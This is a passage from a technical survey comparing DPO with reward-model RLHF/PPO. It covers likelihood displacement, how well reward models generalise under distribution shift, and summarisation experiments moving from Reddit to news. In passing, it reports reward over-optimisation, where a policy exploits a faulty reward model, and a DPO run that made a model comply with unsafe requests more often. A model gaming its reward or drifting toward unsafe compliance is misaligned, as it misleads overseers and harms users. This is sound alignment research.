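Karouzos and colleagues had volunteers compare 60 pairs of forum answers per domain. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. Cohen's kappa between volunteers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.25 and 0.30. GPT-5-nano is therefore roughly as good a judge as one more volunteer, but volunteers are a noisy standard. The check did not cover news summaries, where the study's largest gaps occur.

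Model judges tend to favour longer answers, and this bias does not average out. An objective that makes a model wordier therefore benefits whether or not the extra words help. Janiak and colleagues note that their DPO models tend to write long answers, and their factuality criterion includes completeness, which can also reward length. Under distribution shift, length bias alone can create a gap. If the human summaries are short on Reddit and long in the news set, a model that always writes short summaries loses more often on news, which looks like a failure to generalise. The length-controlled win rate, which Lin and colleagues use on AlpacaEval, adjusts statistically for differences in length but may also remove credit for useful detail.

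Judges can also overlook style. A model trained on the engineering forum may explain a roast turkey in terms of heat and dripping fat, and GPT-5-nano rates the explanation as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to expect a cook's style, the scores of models trained only on the source domain fell by 3 to 4 points. This is a large drop, since most gaps in the test are within 8 points of zero.

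### One training run or several

Training the same method on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model, because the seed sets the order of the training pairs and, for PPO, which answers the model samples and learns from. Karouzos and colleagues fixed their seeds and report one score per setting. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but doesn't show how much the score would vary with another seed. They attribute part of PPO's low score on Reddit to its known instability in training, but without repeat runs it is unclear whether the low score is due to the method or to that particular run.

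Janiak and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts 1,000 times. The intervals measure how much the score would vary with other prompts from the same source, but not how much it would vary between training runs. With 500 test prompts and a win rate of 60%, prompt sampling alone gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, or about 6 points either way for the gap between two such scores.

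Lin and colleagues trained with three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of accuracy. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they are enough to reveal a difference that appears with one seed and not another.

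## What theory says about answers outside the training data

DPO and reward-model RLHF share an optimum when the reward is known. In practice, trainers have only a finite set of preference pairs, and each pair records how two answers compare with each other, not how either compares with answers no labeller saw. Much of the theoretical case against DPO concerns the probability that a DPO-trained model assigns to those unseen answers.

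### Many policies fit the same comparisons

Take a prompt that asks whether the model agrees with some statement. The reference policy answers No 45% of the time, Never 45% and Yes 10%. Labellers compare No with Never, and 80% of them prefer No. Nobody compares either answer with Yes. With β = 1, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the model writes No four times as often as Never. The probability of Yes does not enter the calculation, so all three of these policies reach the minimum:

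| Policy | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Q | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| R | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 | 1.78 |

Policy R answers Yes nine times in ten, although no label favours Yes. It is about ten times as far from the reference policy as policy P is, but R and P have the same DPO loss. This is because the loss depends only on the probabilities that a policy and the reference assign to the labelled answers.

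Suppose a trainer fits a reward model to the preference pairs as well as possible, then finds the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that this policy also minimises the DPO loss on the same pairs. They also show that this procedure cannot produce some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

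The proof uses the fact that a policy's DPO loss is, by construction, the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so the lowest DPO loss can't be below the lowest reward-model loss. For any reward function that attains the lowest reward-model loss, the optimal policy is a reweighting of the reference policy. That policy's implicit reward differs from the original reward only by the normaliser term, which cancels within each pair, so the policy's DPO loss equals the lowest reward-model loss. The two minima are therefore equal, and every policy from exact RLHF attains the DPO minimum.

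To show that the reverse fails, Xu and colleagues need only one example. The reference policy gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and gives $y_3$ zero. The dataset holds a single pair, in which a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \big(b/a\big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A model that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time is therefore a perfect solution for DPO. RLHF can't produce it, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and $y_3$ starts at zero. RLHF puts all the probability on $y_1$.

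Zeng and colleagues trace the extra solutions to the last step of DPO's derivation. Before that step, the problem is to find the reward that best fits the labels, while requiring that the policy be optimal for that reward. DPO drops this requirement and searches over policies directly, which can only add solutions.

The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, but language models never assign one because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. If every answer has a positive reference probability, then any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, and the two sets of solutions are identical. With unanimous labels, both methods approach their minimum only in the limit, but the argument is the same. Exact RLHF can therefore produce either policy from reward models that fit the labels equally well. For instance, it produces policy R if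 the reward model scores No at 0.69, Never at −0.69 and Yes at 4.62, and policy P if the score for Yes is 0.22 instead.

So the theorem's strict half does not apply to real models, at least when the reward model can represent any function. For real models, what matters is which of the many equally good solutions each method reaches, which depends on how training changes the network.

### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

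A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If training could adjust each answer's logit separately, DPO would reach a harmless solution in the example. Its gradient would raise No's logit, lower Never's by the same amount and leave Yes's unchanged. Training would end at about 73% No, 18% Never and 8% Yes.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how training a network with DPO on some answers also changes the probability of others. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. Any other token whose unembedding points in that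 direction gains probability, whether or not it appears in the data.

The effect appears even if the unembeddings are single numbers running from disagreement to agreement, such as −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. Subtracting Never from No gives +1, which points towards Yes. If training moves the hidden embedding by $s$, the logit of Never changes by $-2s$, that of No by $-s$ and that of Yes by $+s$. No becomes more likely relative to Never, which matches the labels, but both become less likely relative to Yes. The ratio of No to Never reaches 4 to 1 at $s = 1.39$, where the model answers No 21% of the time, Never 5% and Yes 74%. The DPO loss is again 0.50.

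The result depends heavily on the reference policy's starting probabilities. If the policy had given Yes 1% instead of 10%, and split the rest equally, the same movement would raise Yes to only 21%.

Razin and colleagues find the same pattern in real models. They used a dataset of statements to which the model replies with one token saying whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated the experiment ten times with different prompts. The probability of the chosen token fell in every setting, by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its largest fall:

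| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other spellings of Sure |

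Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when Llama-3-8B swaps one spelling of "Yes" for another, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Researchers also use the term "catastrophic preference shift" when the lost probability goes to answers outside the data.

Razin and colleagues used direct preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement caused the drop, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

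For answers longer than one token, their analysis yields a score for how likely a pair is to cause trouble. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes along the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, so training it away from one also tends to move it away from the other. In the safety experiment, removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can change hidden embeddings directly, but the scores did identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm.

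Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different explanation, based on the size of the gradients. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen answer and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one, and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

If the chosen answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.004, DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi^-$, is 100 times as large as its gradient with respect to the chosen answer's. With β below 1, as $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the first gradient grows without limit and the second vanishes. One argument is that training then only suppresses the rejected answer, and that the chosen answer also becomes less likely because the two share many tokens.

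The imbalance arises partly from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. A network produces logits, and the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, with magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The gradient with respect to $\pi^-$ explodes, but the chain rule multiplies it by $\pi^-$, and the product shrinks to zero. The part of the argument about shared tokens and patterns still holds, and it is close to Razin and colleagues' account.

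Their simulation still shows the fall clearly. It has 4 prompts and 10 possible answers: 4 that appear as chosen, 4 that appear as rejected and 2 that appear in no pair. A three-layer network initially gives each of the first eight answers a probability of 0.12. Early in DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen answers rise and those of the rejected answers fall. Later, the probabilities of the chosen answers fall too, and those of the two unseen answers rise.

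Yan and colleagues describe this movement of probability as random dispersion, but in Razin and colleagues' analysis the unembeddings determine which tokens gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also suggests that the movement isn't random. It reports that on Pythia-410M, with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, chosen and rejected answers can both lose probability while the margin between them improves, and that probability concentrates on outputs in which the model was already confident.

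Changing the loss to protect the chosen answer has drawbacks. Yan and colleagues gave the rejected answer a smaller β than the chosen one, which slows the fall in the rejected answer's probability. On a poem-writing task with β at 0.1 for the chosen answer, lowering the rejected answer's β below 0.08 no longer brought consistent gains. They suggest that too small a value makes the method similar to SFT. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) control the chosen answer's probability in a different way and also find a trade-off.

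### What IPO's finite margin changes

Suppose every labeller prefers No to Never. In the example with three words on a line, DPO then keeps moving the hidden embedding towards Yes for as long as training continues, and the probability of Yes tends to 100%. IPO stops when the margin reaches $1/(2\tau)$. With τ = 1 the target margin is 0.5, and the model ends at 45% No, 27% Never and 27% Yes. The finite margin limits the shift towards Yes, but the probability of Yes still almost triples, and Never keeps more than a quarter of the probability even though every labeller preferred No.

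With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, and the model answers Yes more than 99.9% of the time before IPO stops increasing the margin. A smaller τ teaches a stronger preference but also displaces more probability, so the bound on the margin keeps displacement small only when the trainer accepts weak preference learning.

The margin also does not determine how probable Yes should be. A policy that answers Yes 90% of the time has zero IPO loss at τ = 1 if it splits the remaining 10% between No and Never at 1.65 to 1. The KL term in IPO's original objective would penalise this policy, but the loss on labelled pairs does not.

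Razin and colleagues' analysis applies to any loss that is convex in the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities and initially rewards a larger difference. This covers both DPO and IPO. They also repeated the one-token experiments with IPO and report similar findings. Those runs measured the chosen token only on the training prompt, so they show that displacement occurs under IPO but don't test how IPO behaves on a new domain.

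### When the reward model is wrong about unseen answers

A defender of DPO can reply that reward models have the same problem. The reward-model loss in the example depends only on the difference between the scores of No and Never, so the score of Yes depends on how the network generalizes. Suppose the reward model represents the three words on the same line as before. Raising No's score above Never's then raises the score of Yes even more. When the gap between No and Never is 1.39, the scores are −2.77 for Never, −1.39 for No and +1.39 for Yes. Exact RLHF with β = 1 then gives 21% No, 5% Never and 74% Yes, the same policy that DPO reached.

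PPO makes matters worse in one respect, because it raises the probability of overrated answers. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge it, citing symptoms such as erroneous and needlessly complex answers. But their theorem implies that DPO can reach the same bad policies, because every policy that exploits a faulty reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

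Reward models may be safer than DPO because their scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to one. Lowering the probabilities of two answers raises the total probability of the others, but lowering two reward scores doesn't automatically raise any other score. This is a better explanation than the one Yan and colleagues give, which is that the gradients on the chosen and rejected scores are equal and opposite. DPO's gradients on the log-probabilities are balanced in the same way, so that can't be the whole difference.

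The KL penalty also gives RLHF a limit that DPO lacks. If all the reward model's scores lie within a range of width $R$, exact RLHF can't change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. The limit is looser when β is smaller. Suppose the reward model scores Yes 0.5 above No. With β = 1, exact RLHF makes Yes about 0.37 times as likely as No, but with β = 0.1, it makes Yes 33 times as likely.

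Xu and colleagues tested the KL penalty's protection in a synthetic setting with 8 prompts and 8 answers, using small networks for both the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had one best answer, and the preference pairs covered only some of the alternatives. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best answer to each prompt, which Xu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty. The result shows that the protection can work, but the setting had only 64 combinations of prompt and answer, and the reward model's errors were moderate enough for the penalty to outweigh them.

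### Coverage as the common cause

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models and DPO make errors for the same reason, which is that the preference pairs cover too few of the possible answers. The example with three answers supports this. Adding comparisons between No and Yes, in which 90% of labellers prefer No, leaves only one policy that minimises the DPO loss, with 78% No, 20% Never and 2% Yes. Exact RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same labels gives the same policy. Labellers don't need to compare every pair of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a chain of comparisons that links all the answers is enough, given enough labels on each link.

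Zeng and colleagues conclude from Xu and colleagues' example that trainers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. They expect reward-model RLHF to be less affected, because the policy learns from its own answers and the reward model can generalise to answers outside the dataset. They also suggest running DPO online to get around the problem.

The rule is hard to apply literally because every preference dataset covers almost none of the possible answers. For a language model, coverage has to mean that the unseen answers are similar enough to the labelled ones for the network to extend the labellers' judgements correctly. Similarity can also mislead, as in the example where raising the probability of "No" relative to "Never" also raised the probability of "Yes". Zeng and colleagues' case for RLHF therefore depends on how well reward models extrapolate,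 which is an empirical question that the theorem does not address.

Yan and colleagues examined a narrower kind of coverage, namely whether the pairs resemble what the model itself writes. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English language model, with DPO on competition mathematics problems. In one setting, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. In the other, the chosen answer was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers to held-out problems and to a second mathematics benchmark that contributed no training data. The share with full marks was:

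| Model | Before DPO | DPO on its own answers | DPO on answers from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baichuan2-13B | 32.2% | 37.1% | 26.8% |
| Baichuan2-33B | 44.5% | 47.5% | 46.6% |

The smaller model gained five points when trained on its own answers and lost over five when trained on the others. For the larger model, the choice of data made less than a point of difference, so DPO does not always suffer from a mismatch. GPT-4 both selected the model's own training answers and graded the results, which may favour training on the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues report, from experiments with different reference models, that DPO improves when the model's outputs are closer to the preference data.

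### From small answer sets to language models

The theorem compares the policies that perfect optimisation would reach, but real training stops well short of that point. Yan and colleagues object that such an analysis doesn't explain how a bad policy would emerge during training. Their own simulation, however, makes hundreds of passes over the same few pairs, whereas DPO on a language model typically makes one pass over the data. They acknowledge that the simulation exaggerates the effects, and suggest treating each simulated answer as a single token, since tokens do recur many times in real training. Razin and colleagues' tests on whole answers are better evidence that displacement matters in practice, but a trainer can't use them to predict how much displacement to expect from a new dataset.

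Exact optimisation is just as unrealistic for PPO. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and the reward model overrates it by 3 points compared with everything else. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives that answer more than 99.9% of the probability. A million samples from the starting model have only about a one in a thousand chance of including it, so PPO would probably never find it unless training first made similar answers common. PPO's failure to reach its optimum can therefore protect it from a faulty reward model, but neither the theorem nor the 8-by-8 test measures how often this happens.

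The results also concern new answers to prompts that appear in the data, while most tests of distribution shift change the prompts. If the preference data contain only Reddit posts, any policy on a news article is compatible with the lowest DPO loss, and any scores for its answers are compatible with the lowest reward-model loss. How either method behaves on the article depends on what the network's weights carry over from Reddit posts. Theorems about freely adjustable policies leave out this effect.

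## Tests of reward accuracy on unfamiliar data

Researchers can measure some of a model's generalisation to new data without generating text. They train a reward model and a DPO model on the same preference pairs, then compare how accurately the reward model's scores and the DPO model's implicit reward rank pairs from a different source. If both models start from the same language model and minimise the same logistic loss, a gap in accuracy must come from how each one scores an answer or from training settings such as the learning rate.

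Other models or people wrote the answers in these tests, so the accuracy does not show what the DPO model, or a policy trained with PPO on the reward model, would write on the new data.

### Early tests on summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, studied a reward model on its own. They tested a public model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, a kind of data it had been trained on. To create a distribution shift, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

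| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and the share it gets right. Translating the summaries reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the posts. Even when the team replaced the posts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected, so the model seems to have judged the summaries largely without using the posts. Such a model will look robust to new prompts, but it can hardly detect when a summary misreports its post.

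Corrupting a small share of the words in the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Heavy corruption reduced its confidence too. The model was therefore most overconfident about answers slightly unlike its training data, the kind PPO produces as the policy starts to move away from the SFT model. However, the study covers only one reward model, and machine translation may blur the differences that the labellers noticed.

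*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared a reward model with DPO's implicit reward, training both on the Reddit comparisons in the same order. The implicit reward was less accurate on the validation pairs across three model sizes and four random seeds. The paper suggests that the cause may be the loss, which is applied only to the final token for a reward model but to every token for DPO. The validation pairs came from the same dataset, so the gap appeared without a change of domain.

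### The first systematic comparison under shift

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO model from each of three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each training run used one of three datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compares answers from several models; in HH-RLHF, people compare an Anthropic assistant's answers; and in Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models they have talked to. Each choice of training dataset gives one OOD setting, tested on the two datasets left out of training, the Reddit summaries, and two collections of compared answers called Nectar and WebGPT. Lin and colleagues ran the two controlled settings, with new answers to UltraFeedback prompts and with news in place of Reddit posts, on Gemma 2B only.

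Averaged over the three language models, the accuracies in the first three settings were:

| Training data | Implicit reward, ID | Reward model, ID | Implicit reward, OOD | Reward model, OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, DPO's implicit reward and the reward model were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the reward model was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy there was 3% lower than the reward model's on average and 7% lower at most. Moving from familiar to unfamiliar data reduced accuracy by far more, about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the reward model.

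The reward model's lead over the implicit reward is consistent but small, and sometimes within the noise. With Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena, the reward model scored 65.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three seeds, and the implicit reward scored 64.3%. The figure of over 90% also seems to count averages over test sets, because on individual test sets Gemma 2B's reward model led in only 11 of 15 cases. Two of its four losses came when it was trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on other chat data. One of its largest leads, about 5 points, came when it was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar, where both prompts and answers are very different.

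Lin and colleagues chose training settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and used the same settings for every other dataset. They trained reward models for one pass over the data, and DPO for two passes with β = 0.03. Accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which β transfers best, so part of the gap between DPO and reward models may come from these settings.

Lin and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO, the online form in which a reward labels the training data, should use a separate reward model. In their version, the language model writes eight answers to each new prompt, and DPO training continues on pairs made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The reward therefore has to score new prompts and new answers at once. They started from a Gemma 2B model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of labels from the reward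 model raised the rate to 13.9%, while labels from the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. This result is consistent with their conclusion, but it comes from one small language model, and they report no spread across runs. They also see a potential benefit of reinforcement learning over plain DPO, but their evidence for this is weaker because they trained no policy with PPO.

### When the kind of shift reverses the result

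*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which shares an author, Yong Lin, with the earlier study, repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It tested changes in wording and changes in subject separately. In the first round, the models were trained on UltraFeedback. The wording tests used test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the subject tests used mathematics and code. In the second round, the models were trained on mathematics. The wording tests used other mathematics problems, and the subject tests used chat and code.

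| Training data | Test | Reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Familiar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Familiar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward model is more accurate than the implicit reward when the wording changes. When the subject changes from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward is more accurate by ten points. When the subject changes from mathematics to chat and code, both are close to chance.

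The paper explains the wording result by following one training step. Suppose that the hidden embeddings stay fixed and only the last layer learns. A step on a pair with answers $y_w$ and $y_l$ then changes the reward model's score for some other answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle,$$

where $h$ is the embedding of a prompt with its answer. Embeddings tend to encode meaning, so an answer that means the same as the chosen one gains score even if it shares no words with it. The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities of particular tokens. If the new answer has similar embeddings but different tokens, the same step can lower its reward, because probability moves to the chosen answer's words from their synonyms.

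In a simplified case, with fixed embeddings and one-token answers, the paper proves that the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training. In an experiment with longer answers, models learned to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, ranking disagreement above agreement in nearly every pair.

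This account predicts no advantage for the reward model when the subject changes, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward should be more accurate there. The evidence that it is more accurate is also mixed. In a side test, Lin and colleagues used the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B's implicit reward got 71.7% right, close to the 72.0% in the table, but its reward model got 83.0%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. The later study used different language models and an extra mathematics test, so it is unclear which difference matters. It also found a 10-point gap on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found gaps of less than 3 points for all their models.

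Both studies trained the implicit reward with DPO's logistic loss, and neither tested IPO. An IPO model's implicit reward is also a sum over token log-probabilities, so it may well share the sensitivity to wording, but this is a guess.

### Reward models compared with each other

Newer work mostly compares how accurate different reward models are on new data. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them to reduce the chance that the reward models had trained on them. They sampled five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models. For each pair of the ten reward models tested, they selected the ten answer pairs on which the two models disagreed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which model was right.

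The resulting ranking differs substantially from that of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test set. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better there, came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs. The leader, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed on 91.6%. These percentages aren't ordinary accuracies, because two reward models compete on every pair, so the ten figures average 50% however good the models are. The ranking also relies on a single judge. Still, ranking high on a fixed test set evidently doesn't guarantee ranking high on prompts chosen to expose disagreement.

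Reward models are also weak at judging style. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of answers that differ only in style, and the best model picked the preferred answer in 70.0% of pairs.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines how training data affects reward accuracy. It trained reward models on four preference datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. It measured how widely each model separated answers and how well the training comparisons connected to those in the test. The second measure is a practical version of the chain of comparisons that theory requires. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave reasonably wide separation but poor connection, and their reward models did worse than one trained on SHP, a set of Reddit votes. SHP had the best connection, but the model trained on UltraFeedback itself was the most accurate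 because it separated answers more widely. If trainers have pairs from the target domain, they could compute both measures before choosing a dataset.

### From scoring answers to writing them

A model can rank answers almost perfectly without being able to generate a correct one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* demonstrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward of a Pythia-1B model was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the reward model, but the same language model failed to generate any valid routes. This result counts against a conjecture Lin and colleagues mention, that the implicit reward generalises worse because DPO must learn the harder task of generating good answers.

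A reward model's accuracy on news pairs directly affects a policy trained with PPO only if the PPO prompts include news articles. That accuracy also matters in best-of-N sampling, where the system generates N answers to the user's prompt and returns the one with the highest reward.

Even on the right prompts, accuracy on ready-made answers can mislead. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used a strong public reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences, so that they could measure the real improvement in a policy. They trained five reward models, each with a different share of pairs written by the policy itself and the rest from UltraFeedback:

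| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback answers would rank the last reward model first, but it was the least accurate of the five on the policy's own answers. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback answers but poorly on the policy's answers led to worse policies and tended to cause reward over-optimisation.

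Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and people prefer A to B and B to C. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks C above B and has an accuracy of 67%. With β = 0.1, exact RLHF on the accurate scores gives A only 37% of the probability, while the inaccurate scores give it 99%. Multiplying the accurate scores by 100 would fix this. Rescaling can't help when a reward model gives widely different scores to answers that the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to those that it does.

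Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a low variance of reward over the policy's own answers makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises it tenfold. In an experiment, they moved the true reward's scores closer together without changing any ranking. The policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate ones. Accuracy matters more the longer training continues, because imperfect reward models stop improving the policy sooner and may then make it worse. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

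Accuracy and policy performance are also loosely connected for ordinary reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between them, and *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) got its best language models from moderately accurate reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), nine reward models in one group scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, while the policies that PPO trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest.

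The training prompts can also limit how much a better reward helps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B against a model judge on questions with known answers, sampling eight answers per question. For 57% of the questions sampled, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a very good judge could provide almost no useful training signal. The judge's calibration stayed fairly steady as the policy changed. It had been calibrated on answers from four other models, and its average score remained 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

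A 3-point lead in ranking accuracy is thus too small to predict that PPO will beat DPO on a new domain. The reward model also separated answers more widely than the implicit reward in all six tests of the 2025 comparison. This advantage doesn't show up in accuracy, and it speeds up reinforcement learning. But a DPO model that ranks other people's news summaries poorly can still write good ones if its reference policy already wrote them well and training on Reddit posts did little damage.

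## Experiments from Reddit to news and between question forums

Several research teams have run the Reddit-to-news test on finished models, to see what they write rather than how they rank answers.

### The original test

Rafailov and colleagues started DPO and PPO from the same SFT model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J fine-tuned on human summaries of Reddit posts. They ran both trained models on the CNN and Daily Mail test articles, with GPT-4 as judge. The judge's instructions stayed the same except that "news article" replaced "forum post". The models generated summaries at two sampling temperatures, which control how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

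| Objective | Reddit, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead over PPO at temperature 0 grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, these scores imply that DPO would beat PPO in 54% of direct comparisons on Reddit and 62% on news. Rafailov and colleagues concluded only that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

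Rafailov and colleagues give no news score for the SFT model, so it is unclear whether either objective improved the news summaries. GPT-4's verdict also depends on how the question is worded. In a direct comparison on Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked about conciseness. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time, so the researchers adopted the second wording. They did not check that wording against human judges on news.

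### Two smaller repeats

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), which proposes a variant of PPO, found the opposite order. The paper trained Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. On Reddit, averaged over three seeds, PPO won 62.3% of comparisons with human summaries and DPO won 52.6%. On news, PPO won 8.5% and DPO 6.0%. Even a model fine-tuned on news articles won only 10.5%, so all these scores are near the bottom of the scale. If the news test used 600 articles, the same as the number of posts in the Reddit test, sampling noise alone could produce a difference of 2.5 points.

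The DPO model also ended up further from the SFT model than the PPO model did, with a KL divergence of 37.3 against 16.3 on Reddit. The two objectives have the same optimum only when their KL penalties are equally strong, so part of PPO's lead may come from the choice of β.

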